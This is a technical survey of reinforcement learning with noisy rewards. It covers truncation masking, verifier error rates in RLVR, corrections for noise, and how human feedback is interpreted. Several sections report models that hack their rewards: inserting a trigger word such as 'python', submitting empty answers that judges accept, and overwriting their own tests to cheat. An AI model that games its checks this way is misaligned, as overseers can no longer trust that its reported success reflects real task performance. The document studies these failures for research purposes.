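With no mask, the update favours answers that finish and discourages answers that run over the length limit. Masking the truncated answers but still counting them in the average keeps the first effect and removes the second. Both effects disappear if the average also excludes them.

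*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compared the three treatments on a 7-billion-parameter model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. When the team left truncated answers out of the average, accuracy among finished answers rose, but the share of truncated answers also rose and overall accuracy fell, which the team describes as apparent reward hacking. Keeping masked answers in the average gave results between those from leaving them out and those from using no mask. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, few answers were truncated and all three models were equally accurate. The model trained without a mask needed fewer tokens, and the team's final recipe has no mask.

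Overall accuracy is the chance of finishing an answer multiplied by the accuracy of finished answers. A filter that drops unfinished answers leaves only the second factor. Suppose short answers always finish and are right 60% of the time, while long ones finish 30% of the time and are right in 90% of those cases. A policy that switches from short to long answers raises its recorded accuracy from 60% to 90%, but its overall accuracy falls from 60% to 27%.

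Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, prove that this is what the filter optimises in PPO, whose baseline network is called the critic. If both networks train only on finished answers, an accurate critic predicts $V_C = \mathbb{E}[R \mid C]$, the average reward given completion $C$. The average update for a whole answer is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - V_C)\,\nabla\log\pi \mid C\big] = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid C]$$

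This agrees with the zero in the baseline table for Composer, where the reward among recorded cases was −0.4 whatever the policy did. If the critic also trains on truncated answers, it predicts the average over all answers, $V$, and the update gains a term:

$$(V_C - V)\,\nabla \log P(C)$$

Finished answers normally score higher than the overall average, so this term pushes the policy towards finishing.

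Zhou and colleagues tested this on programming problems with a 9-billion-parameter model and a limit of 32,768 tokens. When they filtered truncated answers out of both the policy's and the critic's updates, the truncated share approached 100%, while the average reward of the few finished answers rose. With no filter, reward repeatedly collapsed. Filtering only the policy's updates worked best of the three, but two of three repeated runs with different starting critics collapsed. In a separate mathematics test, policy-only filtering reached a best score of 60.7, against 64.1 without any filter. Their full method, which adds two changes that make the critic less sensitive to noisy rewards, reached 65.5 in the mathematics test, and none of its three repeated programming runs collapsed.

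Other evidence for masking is also mixed. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques for reasoning models, found substantial benefits with a limit of 8,000 tokens, where the Skywork team found none. With a limit of 20,000 tokens, the benefit was small and the masked models wrote longer answers. Most answers that exceeded this higher limit were unproductive, such as endless repetition, and deserved a low score.

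Several recent agent recipes mask runs that exceed a limit. *SynPlanResearch-R1* and *Video-o3* (2026) keep these runs in the group average, which is safer by the arithmetic above. *Training Multi-Image Vision Agents via End2End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also masks any run that produces no final answer. An agent can fail to answer any task, however short, so this rule lets it avoid a penalty, as Composer did with broken tool calls, unless the baseline counts those runs as failures.

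Some feedback can be dropped without harm. *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (2026) studies robots that receive one reward at the end of a task, and shows that dropping part of the feedback leaves the average update unchanged if the dropped part averages zero given what remains. For example, once a robot has knocked a glass off the table and broken it, its later movements can't change the result. The penalty for those movements pushes the policy in directions that cancel on average, so removing it only reduces noise. Composer's broken calls don't meet this condition, because the outcome of the task was still undecided when Composer made them.

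## Automatic checkers that give wrong verdicts

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a verifier checks every finished answer and rewards those it accepts, but its verdict can be wrong. Its false-positive rate, $\rho^+$, is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false-negative rate, $\rho^-$, is the share of right answers it rejects.

### How each kind of verifier errs

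Lambert and colleagues checked answers to school-maths problems by comparing the last number the model produced with the answer key. Harder problems have answers such as fractions and formulas, which a model can write correctly in several ways. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a checker that rejects 12/36 because the key has 1/3.

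Most errors by rule-based checkers are false negatives, in which the checker rejects a right answer. According to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the maths answers that these checkers accept are right, but on average they accept only 86% to 93% of right answers. On general-science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of right answers. Acceptance rates also depend heavily on settings that few engineers would think to check. Xin rewrote answers in mathematically equivalent forms and ran them through four configurations of widely used checkers. The strictest accepted 53.8% of the rewrites and the most lenient 95.2%. Xin also found that one configuration wrongly accepts an answer that is off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or more.

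Test suites usually err the other way and accept wrong programs, because a program that fails only on untested inputs will pass. When Jiawei Liu and colleagues gave the coding benchmark HumanEval 80 times as many tests, measured success rates fell by up to 19% to 29%. Rajan built a program that searches for wrong patches that pass the tests, and it found one for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Adding tests can also cause correct programs to be rejected. In Rajan's audit, 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote to repair the suites rejected the correct patch.

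AI agents now also build whole training environments, including the verifier. In *EnvOpt*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave this job to the coding agent Codex, running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Some of its verifiers gave rewards that didn't match whether the model had done the task. After training in Codex's environments, a 4-billion-parameter model's average score across three benchmarks fell from 22.1% to 20.3%. The faulty verifiers may explain only part of the drop, since some environments also had broken interaction logic or let the model skip the behaviour it was supposed to practise.

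Judge models, which read an answer and decide whether it is right, tend to accept too many wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Cai and colleagues measured 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives for a judge model. A rule checker on the same benchmark had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) reports an exception, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

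Some judges approve answers with no content. Zhao and colleagues, whose work is summarised in Gupta and Joshi's survey, submitted single symbols, such as a colon, and stock phrases that usually introduce an explanation. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted these 80.6% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%. These models date from 2024, so current judges may do better, but larger judges were not reliably safer. Polling several judges helps less than it might seem, because they make the same mistakes. The survey cites a panel of nine frontier judges that provided about as much information as two independent ones.

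A proof checker such as Lean certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to translate the original problem into that statement. Suppose the translation of a triangle problem mistakenly assumes that one side is both longer than 5 and shorter than 3. No such triangle exists, so every conclusion follows, and the verifier will reward a useless proof. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman audited five Lean benchmarks and reported 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven. The findings included vacuous statements like this one and unprovable statements. In a system that automatically translated answers into Lean before proving them, 84.5% of the approved answers were right.

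### How much of the signal survives

Suppose first that the errors are random, so that the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the answer is right. A right answer then has an average observed reward of $1-\rho^-$, and a wrong one has $\rho^+$. The difference is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

Statisticians call this Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

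To see what $J$ does in training, let $p$ be the share of the policy's answers to a question that are right. The average observed reward is $\rho^+ + Jp$. Subtracting it as the baseline gives the average advantages:

$$\text{right answer: } (1-\rho^-) - (\rho^+ + Jp) = J(1-p)$$

$$\text{wrong answer: } \rho^+ - (\rho^+ + Jp) = -Jp$$

With a perfect verifier these would be $1-p$ and $-p$. Random errors therefore multiply every average advantage by $J$. As long as $J$ is positive, the average update shrinks by the same factor but keeps its direction.

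For the rule checker on MATH-500, $J = 1 - 0 - 0.104 = 0.896$. For the judge model, $J = 1 - 0.336 - 0.162 = 0.502$. If half the policy's answers are right, right answers get an average advantage of +0.251 from the judge, instead of the +0.5 they would get from a perfect checker.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a large group, the average gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers becomes

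$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}, \qquad q = \rho^+ + Jp$$

| Share of right answers | Gap with a perfect verifier | Gap with the rule checker | Gap with the judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 3.14 | 1.03 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.02 |
| 90% | 3.33 | 2.27 | 1.23 |

On a hard question, where only 10% of answers are right, the rule checker preserves 94% of the gap and the judge preserves 31%. The judge accepts a third of the wrong answers, so it accepts more wrong answers than right ones. The rule checker does worse on easy questions because there are more right answers for it to reject.

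### What random errors do to training

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this into an equation for how accuracy changes during training. In the simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, the share $w$ of wrong answers follows

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(w)}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the observed rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines whether wrong answers become rarer or more common. At $J = 0$ there is no average change.

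They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the verdicts at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems. The table gives averages over five runs.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | $J$ | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
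| 0.70 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model learned when $J$ was above 0, barely changed at 0 and lost nearly all its ability at −0.1. At $J = 0.3$, false positives did 1.4 points more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to their result for late training, but that result implies the opposite. When nearly all answers are right, the equation predicts faster progress if there are no false negatives. The formula for the GRPO gap explains the difference better. On a question the model gets right 12.8% of the time, the gap is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. At 87.2%, the two numbers swap. False positives are therefore more harmful while a model is still mostly wrong, as this one was throughout.

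The equation also predicts that training eventually reaches full accuracy whenever $J$ is positive, and that noise only changes how long this takes. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate". Their runs lasted 1,410 steps, too few to test the prediction, and they left out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. With the penalty, the policy settles where the push from the reward balances the penalty's pull back towards the starting model. A smaller $J$ weakens the push, so final accuracy is lower. El Mansouri and colleagues prove a similar result for GRPO, and in their experiments random flips lowered final accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points.

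More computing power may not close the gap either. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports experiments on two small Qwen2.5 models in which the loss from noisy verdicts persisted even with many more answers per question. This is good evidence against relying on larger groups of answers, but a weaker test of the equation, because the equation concerns longer training and larger groups mainly make each update less random.

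Some models tolerate a lot of noise in their rewards. *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv et al., 2025) reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes the overall $J$ only 0.2. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of the questions were reversed, although $J$ is 0.4 at that level and the theory predicts slower learning.

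An average $J$ can hide questions on which $J$ is negative, as wrong answer keys show. If the key for a question is wrong, the verifier rejects every right answer to it, so $\rho^- = 1$ and $J = -\rho^+$. A random wrong key does little harm, because the policy hardly ever gives that answer and $\rho^+$ is close to 0. A wrong key that matches the policy's most common mistake makes $J$ strongly negative on that question. Zhu and Kang, also in the survey, built keys from the model's own errors. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were wrong.

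### Errors that the policy can trigger

Many verifier errors depend on features of the answer, such as its format or a particular word. Training changes how the policy words its answers, so it can make these errors more common. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls such errors systematic and measures their effect using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these sums exactly, so the researchers could add a fault to the verifier and still track true accuracy.

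| Fault in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
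| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2% of the sums. The "python" fault therefore left both of them much worse than they started.

Suppose a checker accepts any answer that is right or contains the word "python". In a group of four answers, one is right, one is wrong but contains "python", and two are wrong without it. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so GRPO gives the first two answers the same advantage of +1. The model chooses how to write its answer before it has worked out the sum. Early in training, ordinary working earned a reward about one time in five, while writing "python" earned one every time. The Qwen model learned to write something like Python code, followed by a made-up output. When the accepted word was "Certainly" instead, the model began its answer with that word and then did mostly correct arithmetic.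 Once every answer contained the accepted word, every reward was 1, all the advantages were zero, and accuracy stopped improving.

Egashira and colleagues predict which of these will happen with a quantity they call the conditional advantage. For a trigger $t$, it is the average *true* advantage $A^*$ of the answers $y$ that contain it:

$$C(t) = \mathbb{E}\big[A^*(y) \,\big|\, y \text{ contains } t\big]$$

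A positive value means that answers with the trigger are right more often than average. They trained 51 models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of the phrases illustrate the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
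| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

The phrase "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was a slightly worse sign but rarer, and the model learned to solve the sums before the phrase became common. A model cannot exploit a trigger it never produces. For example, an instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so the checker's fault involving that word did it no harm.

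Error rates measured before training do not predict how much harm these errors will do. Suppose 1% of wrong answers contain "python" at the start of training. Then $J$ is 0.99, better than for the rule checker on MATH-500, but it falls to 0 by the end, when every answer contains the word. A lower initial error rate can even lead to a less accurate model. Egashira and colleagues compared a verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer with one that accepted them on both sides. The one-sided verifier made fewer errors at the start, but the models trained with it ended up less accurate. One-sided errors seem to teach a model to guess too high or too low.

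Systematic false negatives do less damage, because the policy can learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. But the policy can't avoid false negatives if the verifier rejects everything in some subject, since no right answer there earns a reward.

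Real judges fail in the same way even when no one has planted a fault. Zhao and colleagues trained a policy against a judge that accepted stock openings, and 94% of its outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Gupta and Joshi describe ten runs against another judge on maths problems. Five collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Zhang trained a model on a coding benchmark whose tests passed some wrong solutions, but these false positives did not grow over 800 steps. They raised the training reward by 8.4 points and hardly changed accuracy on new problems. A likely reason is that a weak judge accepts an empty answer to every question, while a missing test case helps the model only on its own problem.

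### Verifiers and stronger policies

A verifier's errors can also change as the policy improves, because a stronger model's wrong answers are more plausible. Yefan Zhou and colleagues had a judge with no answer key grade answers from increasingly strong models, and the share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 68% to 17%. At 17%, the false-positive rate is 83%, so $J$ (the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate) cannot exceed 0.17 even if the judge accepts every right answer. The judge also rejected 49% of right answers on the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% on the easiest.

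*From Accuracy to Robustness (2025)* reports that rule checkers, by contrast, produce more false negatives as the policy improves. The evidence on judges is less direct because Zhou and colleagues compared fixed models instead of following one policy through training. Judges with an answer key may also be more reliable.

### Correcting for known error rates

If an engineer knows the two error rates, a simple formula makes the reward right on average again:

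$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{J}$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the verifier's verdict, 1 or 0. For the judge on MATH-500, an accepted answer gets a reward of (1 − 0.336)/0.502 = 1.32 and a rejected one gets −0.67. A right answer passes 83.8% of the time, so its average reward is 0.838 × 1.32 − 0.162 × 0.67 = 1. The average for a wrong answer is 0.

In GRPO this correction has no effect, because subtracting the group average and dividing by the standard deviation undo any shift and rescaling of the rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore replace the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be without the noise. They also apply the correction to Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Their largest gain with a real reward model, rather than deliberately flipped verdicts, was on school maths, where a small Llama model trained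 with Dr. GRPO on AceMath-7B-RM's verdicts scored 59.2%, up from 52.5% without the correction. On coding, the gains were 0.1 and 1.5 points.

Noise correction may explain less of the gains than it seems to. In Dr. GRPO, the formula divides every advantage by the same $J$, which has the same effect as giving the reward more weight relative to the drift penalty. For AceMath-7B-RM, this increases the relative weight by a factor of 1.7, which an engineer could do by changing a setting. The GRPO results are also noisy. In one comparison, the simple correction scored 72.8% and no correction scored 76.5%, although GRPO should treat the two alike. That 3.7-point difference is probably chance, and it is larger than the full method's 2.7-point lead over no correction in the same comparison.

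The method also needs the checker's error rates, which can't be estimated from the rewards alone. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated them from about 1,500 examples with known answers, and created the incorrect examples by changing numbers in correct ones. A policy's own mistakes may be harder to spot than these altered numbers.

Another correction, from Cai and colleagues, needs only the false-negative rate, $\rho^-$. It changes the weights of accepted and rejected answers, for example to $\rho^-$ for accepted answers and $\rho^- - 1$ for rejected ones. Right answers then average 0 and wrong ones average $-J$, so the update still makes wrong answers less likely. A small language model estimates the false-negative rate during training by rechecking a sample of the answers that the rule checker rejected. With real verifiers, training with this correction scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than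 training with the uncorrected rule reward. The correction failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys even with the true noise rates, because those errors depend on the question.

Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, applied the first formula to agents that operate a desktop. A vision-language model judged from the final screenshot whether the agent had finished the task. Training with the corrected verdicts raised success rates by an average of 12.6 points over the untrained agent, 5.1 points more than training with the raw verdicts. Sumyk and Kosovan measured the judge's error rates on separate tasks and kept them fixed, so the correction would not adjust if the agent learned to produce screenshots that only made the task look finished.

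### Better verifiers and trusted checks

Replacing the verifier is the most common repair, but it often helps less than the new verifier's test results suggest. xVerify is far more accurate than a standard rule checker at classifying answers, but using it as a reward added only 0.8 points, according to Gupta and Joshi. TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that rechecks only the answers the rules reject, added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower. Rechecking these answers targets the rule checker's main weakness, but it also gives every wrong answer among them a second chance to pass. The survey notes that nobody has reported TinyV's false-positive rate.

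*From Accuracy to Robustness* recommends using rules wherever they work well and combining them with a model elsewhere. It also recommends discriminative verifiers, which output only a verdict, over generative ones, which write out their reasoning first. Generative verifiers were easier to fool, both in static tests and during training.

Engineers can also train a judge to reject known tricks. When Li, Wu and Liu did this, the average number of false positives in a training run fell from 655 to 42. The hardened judge prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original. But a new search found short strings that fooled hardened judges 9% to 31% of the time. The policy in these runs had not found those strings, though a longer run or a stronger policy might.

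An exact verifier may be practical if training uses it only occasionally. Egashira and colleagues used one on every tenth step and the faulty one on the rest. The "Certainly" model still approached normal accuracy, but later. The "python" model collapsed on this schedule, and they had to use the exact verifier on every second step to prevent it. In most cases the model kept using the trigger anyway. The faulty verifier then accepted everything, so the model learned only from the steps that used the exact one.

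Fixing the source of the errors can be cheaper than any of these methods. In Rajan's audit, an automated loop repaired 9 of 11 hackable coding tasks for $3.60. Zhang found that repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half the false positives on that benchmark. These repairs cover only the faults that the audit finds. Gupta and Joshi conclude that no method has yet been shown to handle random, systematic and exploitable errors together.

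### Why did random rewards help?

One result seems to contradict the theory. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to its answers, so $J$ was 0. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, GRPO's limit on how much one update can gain from changing a token's probability. Random advantages cancel on average, but clipping affects likely and unlikely tokens differently, so it can slightly reinforce what the model already tends to do. For Qwen2.5-Math, that includes reasoning in code, which helps it with maths.

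Wu and colleagues suspect that the test problems were in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs. Exploitation* (2026) offers the third explanation, that strong models of any family can improve under random rewards. It calculates that the effect of clipping is too small to matter and reports gains on models other than Qwen.

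Contamination explains well why the gains largely vanished on problems from the 2025 AIME, a maths competition more recent than the model. It doesn't explain the gains on other models. The experiments also used different prompts and clipping settings, so the dispute remains open. A run with random rewards is still a useful control. If it improves a model's score almost as much as a new verifier does, the improvement is weak evidence that the verifier works.

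The dispute matters beyond that one result because so much of the evidence comes from one family of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Most of the tasks are mathematical, and few of the models exceed 32 billion parameters. The finding that a model can tolerate 40% reversed rewards also comes from a Qwen model, Qwen2.5-7B, on MATH-500. Other families can be either more or less fragile. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed under milder noise than Qwen2.5-7B withstood. But when Khalifa and colleagues trained six models on examples that included a little cheating and then let them overwrite their own tests, two Qwen models began cheating within 100 steps, while Llama-3.1-8B cheated rarely or not at all.

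## When the meaning of feedback is unclear

Feedback can mislead a learner even when nobody has made a mistake and the signal arrives intact, because the learner may interpret it differently from how the sender meant it. By contrast, when a checker rejects 12/36 because the answer key has 1/3, the feedback is wrong but its meaning is clear. Suppose a robot vacuum moves from the hall towards the kitchen, its owner calls out "good", and the software records +1. The owner could have meant at least four different things.

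| Reading of "good" | What the +1 stands for | How a learner should use it |
|---|---|---|
| A reward for this step | $r(s,a)$, the worth of this move alone | Add it to later rewards and maximise the total |
| A judgement of the whole plan | $Q(s,a)$, the worth of this move and all that follows | Take the action with the highest score, without adding later scores |
| A comparison with what the robot usually does | The advantage of the move | Make the move more likely, and expect the praise to fade |
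| An instruction | Evidence that this is the right move here | Work out which policy the owner wants |

Q-learning and REINFORCE assume the first reading. When the task is a single decision, such as whether to press a lever, the choice of reading hardly matters because all four favour the praised action. In a task with several steps, the readings can lead to opposite behaviour.

### Pacing in front of a door

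Suppose a teacher wants a robot to go through a door three steps away, which ends the task. The teacher gives +1 for each step towards the door and nothing for a step back. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking straight to the door is worth

$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 = 2.97$$

while stepping forward and back forever is worth

$$1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-0.99^2} \approx 50.3$$

An agent that maximises reward will therefore pace back and forth. Lowering the discount factor $\gamma$ helps only if it is very low. From the last position before the door, going in earns 1, while pacing earns $\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$, which is larger whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.618.

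Now let the robot treat the praise as advice about the current action. It compares the scores $f(s,a)$ of the actions available where it stands and takes the best:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a f(s,a)$$

At every position, stepping forward scores 1 and stepping back scores 0. The robot steps forward three times and goes through the door. It no longer gains anything by pacing, because it does not add up praise over time. Ignoring later scores also suits a teacher who is judging the whole plan, because each score already includes the future and adding later ones would count it twice.

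This rule fails when the teacher gives +1 only at the door. A reward maximiser will pass that value back to the earlier steps, but a robot that reads scores as advice learns nothing about the first two. The teacher can also remove the loop by giving −1 for each step back, which cuts the value of pacing to about 0.5. The safe bonus $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ described earlier works in much the same way, since it subtracts when the robot leaves a state what it added when the robot entered.

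### How people use praise

Whether loops like this matter in practice depends on how people give feedback. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked online participants to train virtual dogs to follow a path into a house and keep out of the garden. In the first experiment, participants saw 24 different dogs each take one step. They responded to each step on a scale from a mild electric shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats.

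Of the 39 participants, 36 gave feedback with at least one profitable loop, judged partly by the participants' own opinions of which punishments a dog would accept for which treats. For 38 of the 39, the best policy for a reward maximiser with a discount factor of 0.99 was to go round in a loop. The pattern was the same whether the scale offered only physical responses, such as a tap or a rub, or only words.

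People might stop creating loops once they see a dog exploit one. To find out, Ho and colleagues had 180 participants train learning programs over ten rounds. Some of the programs maximised reward. Others used Bayes' rule to infer the policy $\pi^*$ that the teacher wanted from the history $h$ of actions and feedback:

$$P(\pi^* \mid h) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

Participants taught both kinds of program to stay on the path, but only those that inferred a policy went into the house consistently. The reward maximisers paced along the path collecting praise. Their teachers did not reduce the praise for intermediate steps, and gave slightly more of it to the maximisers that planned ahead. Simulated teachers who rewarded entering the house, and punished walking backwards or into the garden, could train every program, so the task itself was not the obstacle.

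These experiments are strong evidence that people do not naturally give rewards that are safe to maximise, but weaker evidence for any single alternative reading of feedback. In the first experiment, 15 participants praised correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as the instruction reading predicts. Another 16 praised any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house, as if to signal that the dog was allowed to walk there. A program that interpreted this praise as advice about direction would rate both directions equally. The participants were also not told how the dogs learned, and a trained operator who knew about loops might avoid them.

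Similarly, *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* reports that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it conveys the message. This expectation makes little sense if punishment works only by making an action's consequences worse.

### Praise that fades

The owner in an earlier example stopped praising the robot for vacuuming the kitchen once the task had become routine. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan et al., 2017) interprets this kind of praise as an advantage, as *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) explains.

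Suppose vacuuming is worth 1, sweeping 0.8 and sitting idle 0. While the robot is mostly idle and averages 0.1, vacuuming has an advantage of 0.9 and sweeping 0.7. Later the robot vacuums 95% of the time and sweeps the rest, for an average of 0.99, so the advantage of vacuuming drops to 0.01.

If the owner's scores follow these advantages and the robot treats the scores as rewards, its estimate for vacuuming falls towards 0.01. Its estimate for sweeping, which it rarely updates, may still be near 0.7 from early on. If so, the robot switches to sweeping and appears to have forgotten what it learned.

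MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH, puts the person's score $f$ where a policy-gradient method would put the advantage:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

A score of 0.01 now makes the agent slightly more likely to vacuum, and no old estimate of sweeping can outrank vacuuming. The trainer does not have to respond at every step. MacGlashan and colleagues showed that COACH converges to a local optimum when feedback depends on the policy in this way, and used it to teach several behaviours to a small wheeled robot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended the method to deep neural networks.

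However, people's praise doesn't exactly match an advantage. When a policy always takes the same action, that action's advantage is zero, so a perfectly trained dog should get no praise. Ho and colleagues tested something close to this with a dog programmed to improve regardless of the feedback. Participants praised its correct steps less and less, but the praise was still clearly above zero after seven days of perfect performance. The six-step loop that the researchers tracked had an average total of +0.67 after two perfect days. After seven, the total was +0.19, too close to zero to rule out chance.

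### What a trainer's silence means

A human trainer's silence often carries information about how they judge an action, whereas a blank reward in a monitored MDP carries none about the reward behind it. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) found that trainers differ in when they withhold feedback. Some praise correct actions and ignore mistakes, so their silence suggests a mistake, while others correct mistakes and otherwise say nothing, so their silence suggests approval.

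The table shows how much this can matter. It uses invented response rates and assumes that, before the trainer reacted, the action was equally likely to be right or wrong.

| Trainer's habit | Silent after a right action | Silent after a wrong action | Chance the action was right, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises right actions, ignores wrong ones | 20% | 100% | 17% |
| Scolds wrong actions, ignores right ones | 100% | 20% | 83% |
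| Rarely responds to anything | 90% | 90% | 50% |

Many programs would record silence as a reward of 0. In a one-step task this usually still ranks the actions correctly, because right actions average a higher score than wrong ones. But it discards the evidence that silence provides. If the second trainer stays silent three times after the same action, the chance that the action is right is 1/(1 + 0.2³), or about 99%. A learner that averages scores would record three zeros and keep its initial estimate of zero.

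Loftin and colleagues wrote two algorithms that treat feedback as communication and account for the trainer's habits. One also infers those habits during training. In user studies, both algorithms learned a task with one-step decisions faster than algorithms that treated the feedback as a number. Simulations of longer tasks gave similar results.

The inference is valid only while the trainer is watching. If the second trainer leaves for hours, the robot will count the silence as approval and become very confident in whatever it was doing.

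### Two models of a preference

Training a reward model on people's comparisons, as RLHF does, requires an assumption about what made them prefer one example to the other. For short clips of an agent at work, the common assumption is that people add up the rewards in each clip. The chance of choosing clip $A$ over clip $B$ is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \operatorname{logistic}\Big(\sum_{A} r - \sum_{B} r\Big), \qquad \operatorname{logistic}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

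Knox, Hatgis-Kell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. They call this shortfall regret. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip that starts in state $s_0$ and ends in $s_T$ is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t + V^*(s_T)\Big)$$

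where $V^*$ is the return from acting as well as possible. Someone who chooses by regret prefers $A$ with probability $\operatorname{logistic}(\text{regret}_B - \text{regret}_A)$.

Suppose the robot gets a reward of 10 for reaching the kitchen and −1 for each move, with no discounting. From a distance of $d$ moves, the best possible return is $10-d$. Two clips start four moves away. The robot moves two moves closer in clip A and two moves further away in clip B. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts an even split. The regret of clip A is 6 − (−2 + 8) = 0 and that of clip B is 6 − (−2 + 4) = 4, so the regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer A.

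Most people would surely prefer the robot that is getting closer. Knox and colleagues found that the regret model predicted real preferences better than the summed-reward model, and that the reward functions learned with it produced behaviour closer to what people wanted. They also proved that unlimited preferences generated by regret are enough to recover a reward function equivalent to the true one, whereas the summed-reward model lacks this guarantee in several settings.

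If people choose by regret but the engineer fits a reward as if they chose by summed reward, the learned reward can cause the loop at the door again. In clips that each show one move from the same starting place, a step back has a regret of 2 and a step forward has none, so the fitted reward must be 2 higher for the forward step. Because every clip has the same length, adding the same constant to both rewards would fit the choices equally well. The table compares three possible pairs of rewards for a robot four steps from the kitchen, with a discount factor of 0.99.

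| Learned reward, forward / back | Value of walking to the kitchen | Value of pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / −2 | 0 | −99.5 |
| +1 / −1 | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| +2 / 0 | 7.9 | 100.5 |

All three rewards fit the preferences perfectly, but the last one makes the robot pace. Engineers often shift or rescale learned rewards for convenience, and here a shift of one point changes which behaviour is best.

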